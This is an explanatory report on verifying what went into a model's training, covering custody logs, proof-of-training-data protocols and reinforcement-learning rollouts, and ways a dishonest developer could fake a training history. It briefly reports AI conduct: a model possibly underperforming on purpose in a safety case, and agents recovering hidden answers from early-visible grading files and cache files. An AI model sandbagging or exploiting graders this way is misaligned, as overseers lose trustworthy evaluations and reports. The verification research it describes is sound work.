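# Training signals that never pass through a static corpus

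## What does a training-data log record, and what can it miss?

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called *weights*, that determine what text it produces from a given input. To train the model, the developer usually starts with random weights, feeds it a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and calculates which small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. Applying all those changes at once is one *gradient update*. A long training run repeats this process many times, and the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*.

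Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a single update as

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights before the update, $d_i$ for the batch of data, $s_i$ for the optimizer state (bookkeeping from earlier updates) and $f$ for the training code with its settings. The formula is worth keeping in mind because it lists every way in. Whatever shaped a model came through the batches, through the code, or through the weights and optimizer state it started from.

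The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two broad phases of training. In *pretraining*, the model learns general knowledge from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. In *post-training*, the developer refines the model with further training on selected examples or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. Since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A log that covers only the pretraining corpus therefore leaves out a growing part of what makes a model capable.

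Reinforcement learning is a loop of attempt, grade and update. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a failing test suite. The repository and its tools form an *environment*, the software a model acts in, with its tasks, tools and grader. The model's attempt to fix the bug, including what it writes and what the environment returns, is a *rollout*. The *grader* turns the rollout into a reward, and the update makes successful strategies more likely. Here the grader is the test suite, but it can also be a person or another model. Some algorithms compare attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves or always fails. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One task on the developer's disk can thus produce a hundred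 or more texts that did not exist before the run.

A *static corpus* is a collection of training data that is complete and fixed before the training that uses it begins. *Generated experience* consists of rollouts, rewards and feedback produced only during training. In *on-policy training*, developers train on rollouts from the current or a very recent version of the model, so they cannot prepare that data in advance. Where no program can check an answer, the grader is often a *reward model*, a second model trained on preferences to predict which answers people (or another model) would rate higher.

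### Why test results are not enough

Suppose a rule forbids developers to train any model on a defined class of hazardous biology documents, and regulators have a way to decide whether a document belongs to that class.

The rule is hypothetical, but some developers already leave such material out by choice. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and those of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on language models by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on dual-use biology. The filtered models knew much less of the target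 material and did no worse on unrelated tests. They also resisted deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of that material, whereas safeguards added after pretraining tend to fail within a few hundred steps. The contents of the corpus therefore make a difference, at least for models of this size.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) examines how an outsider could check that a developer followed a rule about training. Shavit calls the developer who makes claims about a training run the *Prover* and the party who checks those claims the *Verifier*. He assumes the Prover will cheat if it can still appear compliant.

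Testing the finished model can put a lower bound on such a Prover's ability to draw distinctions, but not an upper bound. Mahran (2026) argues this formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Any evaluator can tell some inputs apart and not others. A model that draws all the evaluator's distinctions and more can answer as though it drew only the evaluator's, and its answers won't reveal the extra ones. A model that confuses two inputs the evaluator can separate must answer both alike, so thorough testing exposes it. Outside reviewers ran into a practical version of this problem with a Google DeepMind safety case, which argued that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that the model might have underperformed on purpose, so its scores were lower bounds and not trustworthy evidence of incapability.

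Testing is still useful. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is likely to be safe in that respect, and this seems right for a cooperative developer whose model hides nothing. But the biology rule has to hold for uncooperative developers too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also point out that a Verifier may want to know whether a model is open to misuse because someone trained its safeguards away or because they were never good enough. Answering that requires the model's history, because its behaviour alone can't distinguish the two cases.

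A *custody regime* is a set of rules and records that account for everything that went into a model's training, from source to weight update, so that an outsider can check it. The Prover gives the Verifier a *training transcript* containing the ordered data, the settings and code, and a series of checkpoints. The transcript needs *faithfulness*, meaning that the declared data and code produce the declared checkpoints. It also needs *uniqueness*, meaning that the Prover cannot feasibly find a different, false transcript that leads to the same weights. Without uniqueness, a Prover could train on hazardous documents and then present a clean history that fits the finished model equally well.

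The biology rule, "no hazardous documents", is also demanding because it applies to 100% of the training data. Baker and colleagues count a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data as within the scope of their verification methods, but not necessarily a rule about 100% of it, since a small amount of computing is enough to break the stricter rule. The retraining attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% of the number in the original run.

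### One document's path into the weights

If a virology article in the prohibited class turns up in a web crawl, a good corpus log first records where the article came from. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually full log for a family of open models from Swiss public institutions. The team reviewed each dataset's upstream source, revision, licence and component datasets, and applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively to crawls made before the owners objected. Some entries can only note a gap. For an image dataset that had kept only the address of a hosting service, the team recorded that it had no technical means of applying opt-outs by domain.

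The next step is filtering. O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for terms on a blocklist and, in the main pretraining data, removed those with two or more hits, 8.42% of the total. For the smaller final portion of the data, they also tried having a classifier review the flagged documents and removing only those that scored above a threshold, which lowered the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The log entry for the virology article should therefore give the filter's version, the threshold and the score. Even with these details, the log can miss filtering errors. An article that covers the same material in unusual vocabulary can pass the filter, and its entry will show no sign of a problem.

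Suppose the article gets through. The developer computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes unrecognisably if even one character of the file changes. If the developer publishes the hash early, it becomes a *commitment*, which fixes the file's content without revealing it, so the developer can no longer swap the article for a harmless one. A hash identifies only one exact file, so a blacklist of hashes would not catch a translation of the article, and the Verifier needs some way to classify the content behind the hash.

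The data loader then turns documents into batches and determines what the model sees, which can differ a good deal from what is on disk. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, release both for their open models: a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned pretraining text, and the mix of about 6 trillion that they drew from it, in which some documents may repeat. Xu and colleagues freeze the list of datasets before each stage, because their sampling order depends on the whole list and a late change would make the loader silently skip or repeat documents. Their first run of the smaller model accidentally left out the English web, mathematics and code subsets, because the corpus was scattered over personal directories with no single manifest and the launch scripts included only part of it. The team discarded the run, partly for that reason. Poor test scores accompanied this omission,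 but a few hundred extra documents would probably not have lowered the scores noticeably.

Finally, a batch containing the article reaches the model and produces an update, but the article's presence in the batch does not show how much the article contributed. The Apertus models, for example, train with a method that excludes a random subset of tokens from the prediction targets to keep the model from memorising text word for word. To link the article to a change in the weights, the log must record the update itself. Such records are rare. *SciCheck* (2026) finds that most integrity tools check the data and not the training process, and that none produces a record an outsider can audit independently.

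Liu and Sharma's system looks like an exception. It writes a signed chain with one record per update. Each record contains a compact fingerprint of the weights and optimizer state before the update, a hash of the batch, and a fingerprint of the result. In their tests, the system re-ran a random 1% of updates to check that the declared code gave the recorded result. A Verifier with access to the data can then check whether training used a particular document. The system slowed pretraining of a two-billion-weight model by at most 19%, which is encouraging, though the largest models are far bigger.

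### Four signals that take another route

All of this assumes that the article was a file before training began, which may not hold when a model trains in an environment. The developer can log the environment's tasks and grader, but the rollouts appear only when the model acts. A biology environment whose grader encodes expert knowledge could, in principle, reward answers that match a prohibited document even if no copy of it is on disk.

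If a model can search the web while it trains, a virology article can enter a rollout without going through the corpus filter. The *Deep Ignorance* models give some reason to worry about this, because they lacked the hazardous knowledge but could use it when it appeared in their prompt, as it would if a search tool supplied it. Whether the model also retains any of the article in its weights is a separate question.

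Feedback can leave even less of a trace. A rater who knows the prohibited material may prefer answers that come closer to it, but the log records only which answer the rater chose.

Inherited weights enter training as the starting value $\theta_0$ rather than through the batches. Ettinger and colleagues note that the leading open research on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards had all built on models whose makers did not disclose their pretraining data. Apertus 1.5 also starts from earlier checkpoints, but these are documented and come from the same project. Shavit notes that a Prover could exploit the starting point to commit fraud, reporting one long run as several short ones that each begin where the last ended. The proposed remedy is to require every run to start from random weights that a short seed can regenerate. Taken literally, this would forbid building on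 any existing checkpoint, including one's own.

The table puts the same four questions to each signal, with an ordinary corpus document for comparison.

| Signal | Did the content exist before training? | Who produced it? | Can a Verifier replay it? | How does it reach the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus document | Yes | Its author, or a model that wrote it beforehand | Yes, from the stored file and loading order | As text |
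| Environment | The task and grader did; the rollouts did not | Task builders, then the model and the software together | A saved rollout, yes; a fresh attempt may come out differently | As a score on text the model wrote |
| Live tools and web | Often, though perhaps in another version; some results arise on request | Site owners and tool operators, mostly strangers to the developer | Only if the developer saved the response | As text in the rollout, together with a score |
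| Human and AI feedback | Not when it judges fresh answers; older preference sets did | Raters, users or another model | The recorded score, yes; a person's judgement, no | As a score, often through a reward model |
| Inherited weights | Yes | An earlier developer, often another company | The file copies exactly; its history needs the earlier developer's transcript | As numbers already in the weights |

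Much of what current logs lack is missing only because nobody saved it. Rollouts are text, and a developer can store them with their rewards, the grader's version and the checkpoint that produced them. The reinforcement-learning datasets that Ettinger and colleagues describe consist of prompts, so a custody log would have to add the model's replies. Some feedback has already been saved. Xu and colleagues released the pool of candidate answers they used for preference training and the preference pairs they built from it. A regulator could order developers to keep more of these records.

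Ordering a record does not help if nobody can make it. A rater's reasons go unrecorded unless someone asks for them, and if an earlier developer deleted its training data, the next developer cannot log it. Web pages are an intermediate case. The developer can save a copy, but once the original changes, the Verifier may have only the Prover's claim that the copy is genuine.

Timing is the harder limit. A commitment is useful because the Prover makes it before knowing the final weights, and so cannot tailor the declared data to fit them. But the Prover cannot commit to the text of rollouts the model has not yet written, and Shavit concedes that it is not obvious how to extend early commitment to this kind of reinforcement learning.

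## Why do proofs of training data fail when the data are made during training?

The most direct way to check a training transcript is to repeat the whole training run and see whether it produces the same weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government doing this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Practical schemes therefore repeat only parts of the run.

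An early version came from the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. In the scheme that Berghoff (2020) describes in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, the developer saves checkpoints and signs a single hash that covers the data, the settings and all the checkpoints. The Verifier then picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random and reruns them. If the run has $m$ segments, the developer has falsified $a$ of them and the Verifier reruns $v$, the chance that the fraud goes unnoticed is roughly

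$$p \approx e^{-av/m}$$

If 5 of 2,500 segments are falsified and a verifier reruns 50 at random, the chance of missing all 5 is about 90%. A developer may need only one false segment to cheat, because they can also lie about how many training steps it contained and put a large amount of undeclared data into it.

In 2021 Jia and colleagues introduced *proof-of-learning*, which uses partial reruns of training to settle disputes over who owns a model. The real owner can produce a training transcript that leads to the weights, and faking one was supposed to take a thief more computation than training honestly. However, *SciCheck* cites later work in which attackers used less computation than honest training takes to build transcripts that passed the check.

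Shavit considers a harder case, in which the Prover ran the training itself, knows the true transcript and might be willing to pay double the cost of a run to conceal a violation. In Shavit's plan, AI chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, and the Prover must supply a transcript that explains each recorded snapshot. Without further rules, the Prover can trivially satisfy this requirement by claiming that the snapshot was the random starting point and that no training had happened yet.

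### Retraining, memorization and the seed

Choi and colleagues developed a concrete protocol for this problem, which they call *proof-of-training-data*. It combines three tools.

Segment retraining comes from the proof-of-learning literature. The Verifier loads the checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data that the Prover declared for segment $i$, and obtains new weights $\hat{W}_i$. These should lie close to the Prover's own checkpoint $W_i$, though small hardware differences usually prevent an exact match. The Verifier accepts the segment if

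$$\frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|_2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\|_2 + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|_2\right)} < \epsilon$$

The numerator is the distance between the two results, and the denominator is the average distance that the two runs moved from their common start. An error of 0.05 means that the results differ by a twentieth of that average distance. The tolerance $\epsilon$ has to be loose enough for honest reruns to pass. Retraining is the most reliable of the three tools, but it takes so much compute that the Verifier can use it on only a few segments.

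The memorization test is cheap enough for all of them. A language model temporarily overfits to text it has just seen, and the effect fades as training moves on. For a document $d$ and weights $W$, Choi and colleagues measure

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss is the model's prediction error. On average, this value is highest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the document. The Verifier samples 1% of each segment's documents and looks for the jump. If the Prover invented some checkpoints by interpolating between two real ones, the loss curve can look perfectly smooth, but the jumps will be missing. A variant of the test gives an upper bound on the share of the declared documents that the Prover skipped.

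Retraining and memorization both test faithfulness, but they don't rule out a second history that would also pass. A Prover might start from weights chosen to be close to the final ones. It might also use its knowledge of the current weights to construct or reorder documents so that the next update moves the weights in whatever direction it chooses.

The third tool, a seed computed from the data, takes these choices away from the Prover. Before training, the Prover hashes every document, joins the hashes together and hashes the result:

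$$s = H(h_1 h_2 \cdots h_n r), \qquad h_i = H(d_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $h_i$ is the hash of document $d_i$, and $r$ is a 32-bit number that the Prover picks to allow runs on the same data with different seeds. Symbols written side by side are concatenated. Public random-number generators turn $s$ into the initial weights and the order of the documents, so changing one character in one document changes $s$, the initial weights and the entire order.

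The Verifier can recompute $s$ from the hashes alone. To check that training followed the resulting order, it samples documents from a segment and counts how many show a memorization jump above the median for the whole dataset. If the declared order were false, about half would exceed the median. To swap the virology article for a harmless one in its declaration, a Prover would therefore have to present checkpoints that fit a completely different order. Choi and colleagues believe that finding such a training history is computationally infeasible, but they argue for this informally and do not prove it.

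### What the experiments caught

The 2023 experiments used small models. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave 18 segments. They also examined public checkpoints of Pythia models with up to one billion weights and found that the memorization effect was clearer in larger models.

Excluding any retraining, the Verifier's checks added about 1.3% to the compute used for training. For each segment, the Verifier computes losses on four samples, each 1% of the segment's size, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text.

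The memorization test caught interpolated checkpoints and transcripts spliced from two separate runs, and the test for skipped data detected omissions as small as 5%. Hidden additions were harder to find, since a Verifier can't test whether a model memorized documents the Verifier doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% code from GitHub to a single segment. The memorization test missed both additions, but the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and the Verifier found an obvious mismatch when it retrained the segment.

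Retraining can therefore expose even a small addition, provided the Verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, because the Verifier would have no reason to choose those segments. If a Prover altered one of the 18 segments and the Verifier chose three at random, the chance of catching it would be one in six. This is a serious weakness for a rule that forbids even a few hundred biology documents, and it exists even without reinforcement learning.

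Newer systems have narrowed that gap. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the statistical checks from 2023 did not reliably detect added data. Their own system, which keeps a record for each update, detected additions, omissions and substitutions almost every time once enough data had been changed for a known poisoning attack to work.

### Why the seed needs the data first

The seed is computed from the hashes of all the training documents, including the last, and the initial weights depend on the seed. In on-policy training, the last document is a rollout that the model writes near the end of the run, and its text depends on all the earlier weights, including the initial ones. The Prover would therefore need the seed to start the run but couldn't compute it until the model had written the last rollout.

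Shavit saw no obvious way to extend early commitment to data made during training, but left the question open. Choi and colleagues say outright that their protocol does not apply to online or reinforcement learning, because the defence of uniqueness can't work when the data are unknown in advance. The problem arises only when data are generated during training. A developer that trains on a finished set of preference pairs can hash the set beforehand like any other corpus.

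Hashing the tasks, the environment's code and the grader, which all exist before the run, would not determine the rollouts that the updates come from. The resulting seed could fix the order of the tasks, and also the initial weights if the run did not start from an existing checkpoint.

A deeper problem, which neither paper spells out, is that on-policy training violates an assumption of the ordering defence. The defence works because an honest Prover chooses its documents without knowing which weights they will update. In on-policy training, the model uses its current weights to write the text that will update them. A Verifier that required data to be chosen without knowledge of the weights would have to reject every honest on-policy run.

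A dishonest Prover could exploit this by training on the virology article, noting how the weights change, and then searching for a batch of harmless-looking rollouts whose combined update is close to the same change. If it put those rollouts in the transcript, retraining would confirm that they lead to the declared checkpoint. Choi and colleagues cite attacks of this general kind from the proof-of-learning literature, but did not try one on rollouts. It would probably be much harder there, because each rollout has to look like a real attempt at its task and earn the reward recorded in the transcript. That difficulty is still a weaker assurance than the seed gives for a fixed corpus.

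### A new seed for every batch

Choi and colleagues offer an extension for the *batch-online* setting. The Prover receives a dataset $D_1$, trains on it, receives $D_2$, trains on that, and so on. For each dataset, it computes a new seed and uses it to shuffle the data. They say this works as long as each dataset is large enough that the Prover can't find a particular order by trying seeds.

In reinforcement learning, each round of rollouts could be treated as one dataset, but whether the shuffle protects anything depends on how many gradient steps use that round. Choi and colleagues do not discuss this, so what follows is an inference from the arithmetic of a gradient update.

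Take a hypothetical run in which all $B$ rollouts of a round go into a single step. The update depends on the average

$$g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} g_j(\theta)$$

where $g_j(\theta)$ is the gradient from rollout $j$, and all of them are computed at the same weights $\theta$. An average does not depend on the order of its terms.

A toy model with one weight illustrates the contrast. The weight starts at 0. One rollout pulls it towards 4 and the other towards 0, and each step moves the weight half the average distance to its targets.

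- If both rollouts go into one step, the average target is 2 and the weight moves to 1. Swapping the rollouts changes nothing.
- If each rollout gets its own step, the order matters. With the 4 first, the weight goes to 2 and then back to 1. With the 0 first, it stays at 0 and then goes to 2.

The ordering defence works only in the second case and does nothing in the first, however large the dataset is. A round of 512 rollouts has more than 10^1,100 possible orders, which easily meets the condition that there be too many to search. But every order gives the same update, apart from rounding differences that the Verifier has to tolerate anyway. A Prover that composed the batch to push the weights in a chosen direction therefore still gets that push after the seed shuffles the batch.

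Splitting each round into several steps restores some protection, because the order of the rollouts then determines which ones share a step and which weights are used to compute their gradients. How much protection this restores is unclear. If the weights barely change during a round, each rollout's gradient is almost the same in any step, so the total change hardly depends on the order. The Prover also knows the weights at the start of every round, when it produces the data.

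The order would be difficult to check in any case. The memorization test identifies only the segment a document belonged to, so Choi and colleagues require at least two checkpoints per pass through a dataset. Reinforcement learning would likewise need at least two per round, but a round that consists of a single step has no intermediate state to save.

### What a replay can still show

Faithfulness is much easier to preserve than uniqueness when the data are made during training. An update calculates new weights from the old weights and a batch in the same way whether the batch came from a static corpus or from the model itself. If the Prover saves the rollouts, the rewards and anything else that enters the calculation, the Verifier can rerun a reinforcement-learning update like any other. The memorization test would need some rethinking, since it relies on training to lower the loss on a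 document, while reinforcement learning also raises the loss on badly graded rollouts by making them less likely.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes replay more precise for a company that pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model and wants to check that the provider did the job as ordered. The provider commits to its checkpoints after training, and a committee then reruns randomly chosen intervals. At the end of each interval, the committee compares gradients instead of weights, because update steps such as capping or rescaling the gradient can shrink the trace that a deviation leaves in the weights. It looks at the whole distribution of differences, since a single overall figure can hide a manipulation concentrated in a small share of the gradient's entries. Su and colleagues measured honest reruns on ten types of GPU to decide how much difference to allow.

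They also built an attack that altered selected answers while leaving benchmark scores nearly unchanged. It got past each of three older methods, including proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, in at least one setting, but it never got past OVIG. With 2,000 training steps per interval, the checks on a Qwen3 language model increased computation by 14.3%.

OVIG assumes a schedule declared in advance. Before the provider starts, the company publishes the initial model, the dataset, the data order and the random seeds, which together determine every batch. The tests covered language, image-classification and image-generation models with fixed datasets. The gradient comparison could presumably work on saved rollouts too, but the company could not publish them as a dataset before training. OVIG's division of roles is also easier to handle than a custody regime's, because the company chooses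 the data and only the provider is under suspicion. A developer that trains its own model does both jobs.

Stronger cryptography doesn't remove the need to have the data before training starts. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) replaces sampled reruns with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Every training step has a proof, so verification doesn't depend on picking the right segment to rerun. But the trainer must first commit to all the data it may use, and each step's proof shows that the batch came from that set.

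Liu and Sharma's system needs no such schedule, since it commits each batch as training uses it. They say it works for any self-contained update function, which should include reinforcement learning updates, although they tested it only on ordinary language-model training. This makes it the most promising of these systems for faithfulness, but it can't guarantee uniqueness, because it is designed to accept any record in which the declared code and batches produce the recorded weights. A Prover could secretly train on the hazardous documents, compose rollouts that lead to similar weights, and then use the system to record a second training run on those rollouts, in which every update would be genuine.

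### Constraints that could replace the order

Baker and colleagues agree that a random data order is incompatible with online learning. They suggest that the gap "may be addressable" if the Verifier can check that nobody generated the online data in a way that helps an attack. They also list further constraints that a declared history would have to satisfy, and the table shows the main ones. The last column is an inference from how each check works, except for the entry on data order, which comes from Baker and colleagues.

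| Constraint | What the Verifier checks | When the model writes its own data |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | A public generator and the seed reproduce them | Works only if the run starts from scratch |
| Random data order | The order follows from the seed | Does not apply |
| Limited computing | The Prover had no spare computing to build a false history | Still works |
| Intermediate results | A rerun reproduces gradients and other values inside the calculation | Works if the Prover saved the rollouts |
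| Logged values | A rerun reproduces values that chips or network monitors recorded | Works if the Prover saved the rollouts |
| Time and order | Values arose within a set interval or in a set sequence | Still works, and carries more of the weight |
| Consistency with known trends | Weight changes, memorization and performance follow the usual patterns | Needs new measurements of what is usual |
| Data and code | The data look as expected and the code has the form of gradient descent | The code check works; the data check is harder |

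The code check guards against a crude but effective fraud, in which the "training" code ignores the data and overwrites the weights with values computed earlier. Baker and colleagues would require separate parts of the code to compute the loss, compute the gradient and apply a simple update rule. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms fit this form.

Checking the data is harder. A Verifier could compare word frequencies with those of normal text, use a trained model to look for anything odd, or ask where the data came from. For synthetic data, Baker and colleagues propose that the Prover hand over the program that generated it. For a rollout, that program includes the checkpoint, the environment and the random numbers used to choose each token. They warn that someone can also generate synthetic data maliciously, so the generator may need auditing too. For example, someone could build a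 biology environment that rewards the contents of a prohibited article, and its rollouts might pass every statistical test because they are exactly what the declared environment produces.

The time constraint seems the most useful replacement for advance commitment. Baker and colleagues mention making a workload's outputs depend on a value that the Verifier supplies, for instance through the sampling seed, which fixes a model's random choices. They do not work this out for reinforcement learning, but it might go as follows. Before each round, the Verifier sends the Prover an unpredictable number to use as the sampling seed. The Prover generates the rollouts and returns a hash of them before it receives the next number. Later, the Verifier regenerates a random sample of the rollouts from the saved checkpoints.

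The data would still not exist before the run, but the checkpoint, task and seed would almost completely determine the model's words, so the Prover could no longer compose a convenient rollout or produce a thousand and keep the best. This restores much of the protection that the ordering defence provides. The model's outputs must be exactly or almost exactly reproducible, which Baker and colleagues think is achievable with little overhead. The Prover must also stay in contact with the Verifier throughout the run, which may last months.

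*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a training network that already does part of this. Outside participants produce the rollouts and attach a small fingerprint of the model's internal values for each token. Validators use the fingerprints to check that each rollout came from the current checkpoint and not an outdated or altered one. The network checks its contributors this way, whereas a custody regime would have to check whoever runs the training. Matching internal values also show only that the right model processed the text. To show that the model chose the words, the Verifier also needs to control the random numbers.

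Even with that control, the seed governs only what the model writes. A rollout also contains whatever the environment returned, such as a program's output or a file's text, and the Prover usually runs the environment. The Prover could write a tool that returns specially composed text at the right moment. It could also manipulate the reward, and work on verifiable reward models, such as *VRMaaS* (2026), has only recently begun. Baker and colleagues say that it is unclear which set of constraints would rule out every false history, and that the existing constraints have had only limited experimental testing.

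## What enters a model through a reinforcement-learning environment?

An environment for a coding task usually starts from a *container image*, a frozen copy of an operating system with its programs and files, so that every attempt begins in the same condition. The image includes the code repository at one point in its history. The *prompt* states the task, such as fixing a bug, and the *tools* determine which actions the model can take. Composer 2, a model from the coding-tool company Cursor, can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search the codebase and the web (Cursor Research Team, 2026, *Composer 2 Technical Report*). The environment also has *hidden state* that the model isn't supposed to see, such as the reference answer or the database behind a simulated service. After the attempt, the grader inspects the result and returns a reward. Barber and Denain report that coding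 environments often contain a single task, whereas a simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds.

The Cursor team write a rollout as a series of actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ and environment responses $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ that follow a prompt $x$. The model picks each action with probability

$$\pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for its weights and $h_i$ for everything that came before the action: the prompt, the earlier actions and the responses to them. Every response becomes part of the input for later actions, so a file in the image can influence everything the model writes after opening it. The model does not necessarily learn to predict the file itself. The Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, describe the training of Occamy-1.0, a model for office work, in which only the tokens that the model produced count as training targets.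 Text from tools serves as context.

### One update from eight attempts

Suppose the model tries to fix the bug eight times and passes the tests twice. The grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Algorithms in the family of GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compare each reward $r_j$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$:

$$A_j = r_j - \bar{r}$$

The average here is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets an *advantage* of +0.75 and each failed attempt gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens of passing attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

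To see what this does to a probability, take a toy model that begins each attempt either by reading the failing test or by editing code straight away, with a 50% chance of each. Four attempts read first, and both passes are among them. Let $z$ be the log-odds of reading first, which start at 0. Raising $z$ slightly increases the log-probability of a "read" choice at a rate of 0.5 and decreases that of an "edit" choice at the same rate. The average gradient over the group is

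$$\frac{1}{8}\Big[(2 \times 0.75 - 2 \times 0.25) \times 0.5 + (4 \times -0.25) \times (-0.5)\Big] = 0.125$$

With a step size of 1, $z$ rises to 0.125 and the chance of reading first rises from 50% to about 53%. Half of that increase comes from the four failed attempts that edited first. In a real model, the same step changes weights that also affect many other choices.

A single wrong grade would change the value assigned to every attempt in the group. If a faulty test passed a third attempt, the average would be 0.375, the genuine passes would drop to +0.625, and the failures would drop to −0.375. A verifier therefore can't recompute the update from the successful attempts alone.

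The training code matters too. The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which the Cursor team decided against because it can magnify trivial differences. If all eight attempts pass but one scores 0.99 because of clumsy style, division gives that attempt an advantage of about −2.6. With the same division, a pass in the earlier example would get only +1.7.

Some developers don't use groups of attempts. In Occamy's final stage, the model attempts each task once, and a second network, the *critic*, estimates how much reward to expect. To replay such an update, a Verifier would also need the critic's weights at the time of the update.

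The reward isn't always the only training signal. Rollouts for Composer 2.5 can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a single final score gives little indication of where a rollout went wrong. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after the model calls one that doesn't exist. It then trains the model to produce the same probabilities without the hint as it does with it. The hint changes the weights even though it wasn't in the original prompt or rollout.

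### What a corpus log would miss

A corpus log of the bug-fixing run might contain only the prompt. In the test set that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions, the median task description is 390 characters long, or roughly 100 tokens. Eight rollouts of 100,000 tokens each would add 800,000 tokens that the log leaves out. It would lack:

- **The rollouts**, including the failures, since they move the probabilities as well.
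- **The environment's responses**, such as test output and the contents of opened files.
- **The grader's code, in every version.** The Cursor team sometimes added rewards during training, after noticing, for instance, that the model had begun to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments.
- **The discarded attempts.** Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, run more tasks than they need and throw out any task on which all attempts earned the same reward. Discarded rollouts don't change the weights, but the choice of what to discard does.
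- **The curriculum**, meaning the rule that chose the tasks. Composer 2 saw harder tasks more often late in training, with difficulty judged partly by how many turns the rollouts took.

The log would also need to record which weights generated each part of a rollout. Cursor's servers can load new weights in the middle of a rollout, so its beginning and end may come from different versions of the model. This complicates regenerating rollouts from a saved checkpoint.

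Container images are a more ordinary gap, and probably an easier one to close. The Accio Team fills some of Occamy's practice workspaces with documents from public datasets and GitHub repositories. A virology article in such a workspace could reach the model without passing through the corpus filter, unless the developer also runs the filter on images. Even then, a filter that looks for words would miss some of what a capable model can read. In tasks where Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a deleted feature, it once recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file and another time decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring tools.

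### Knowledge in the task and the grader

Scanning every file in an environment would still not account for what its designer knew. Whoever writes a test for a bug fix has to know what correct behaviour looks like, and every reward passes on a little of that knowledge. A grader that gives partial credit for each correct step of a procedure probably passes on more of it than a grader that checks only the result. Experiments are needed to determine how much a model can learn this way.

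Choosing the tasks also takes knowledge. For some of Occamy's tasks, the Accio Team start from real work assignments and compare successful with unsuccessful attempts to identify which abilities made the difference. They reduce the result to an abstract specification and withhold the original assignment, its answer and its grading rubric from later stages of the process. This is a sensible precaution against copying old tasks, but a Verifier who inspected only the finished task would find no trace of the assignment that shaped it.

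Graders can also expose information that their designers meant to hide. During Occamy's training, agents sometimes recovered answers from grading files that became visible too early. The team now add those files only after the agent's process has ended.

### Tasks that do not exist before the run

Some environments have no finished list of tasks to log. Zeng and colleagues built 400 environments, each with a prompt template, a program that can generate an unlimited number of problems and a program that checks answers. In one, the model has to sort an array of numbers. In another, the environment generates a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original. The environment can check the answer without solving the problem itself.

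The difficulty depends on how well the model performs. Training starts at level 0, and the environment counts correct answers at the highest level reached so far. After enough attempts, if at least 90% are correct, it opens the next level, which for sorting means longer arrays. It also drops the easiest levels when the range gets too wide. Each environment has its own range, and when the team trained four models on 256 environments, the highest levels reached after 400 steps ranged from 0 to 12.

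This adaptation seems to help. When the team capped the difficulty of sorting problems at a fixed, low level, the model eventually solved them all and the learning signal disappeared. The team also tested a model with 1.5 billion weights that had stopped improving on a fixed set of about 136,000 problems. Training it in all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while more training on the old problems raised it by 0.49 points with over three times the compute. These models are small, but developers of much larger ones have the same reason to adapt difficulty. Composer 2.5 came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones throughout the run.

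The *RLVE* design is workable for a custody regime, even though the Prover can't commit to the problems in advance because they depend on how well the model does. The Prover can instead commit to the 400 programs that generate the problems, the rule for raising the difficulty and the random seed. If it also saves the graded rollouts, a Verifier can work out which problem should have come next at every point. People wrote the programs by hand, and others can read them.

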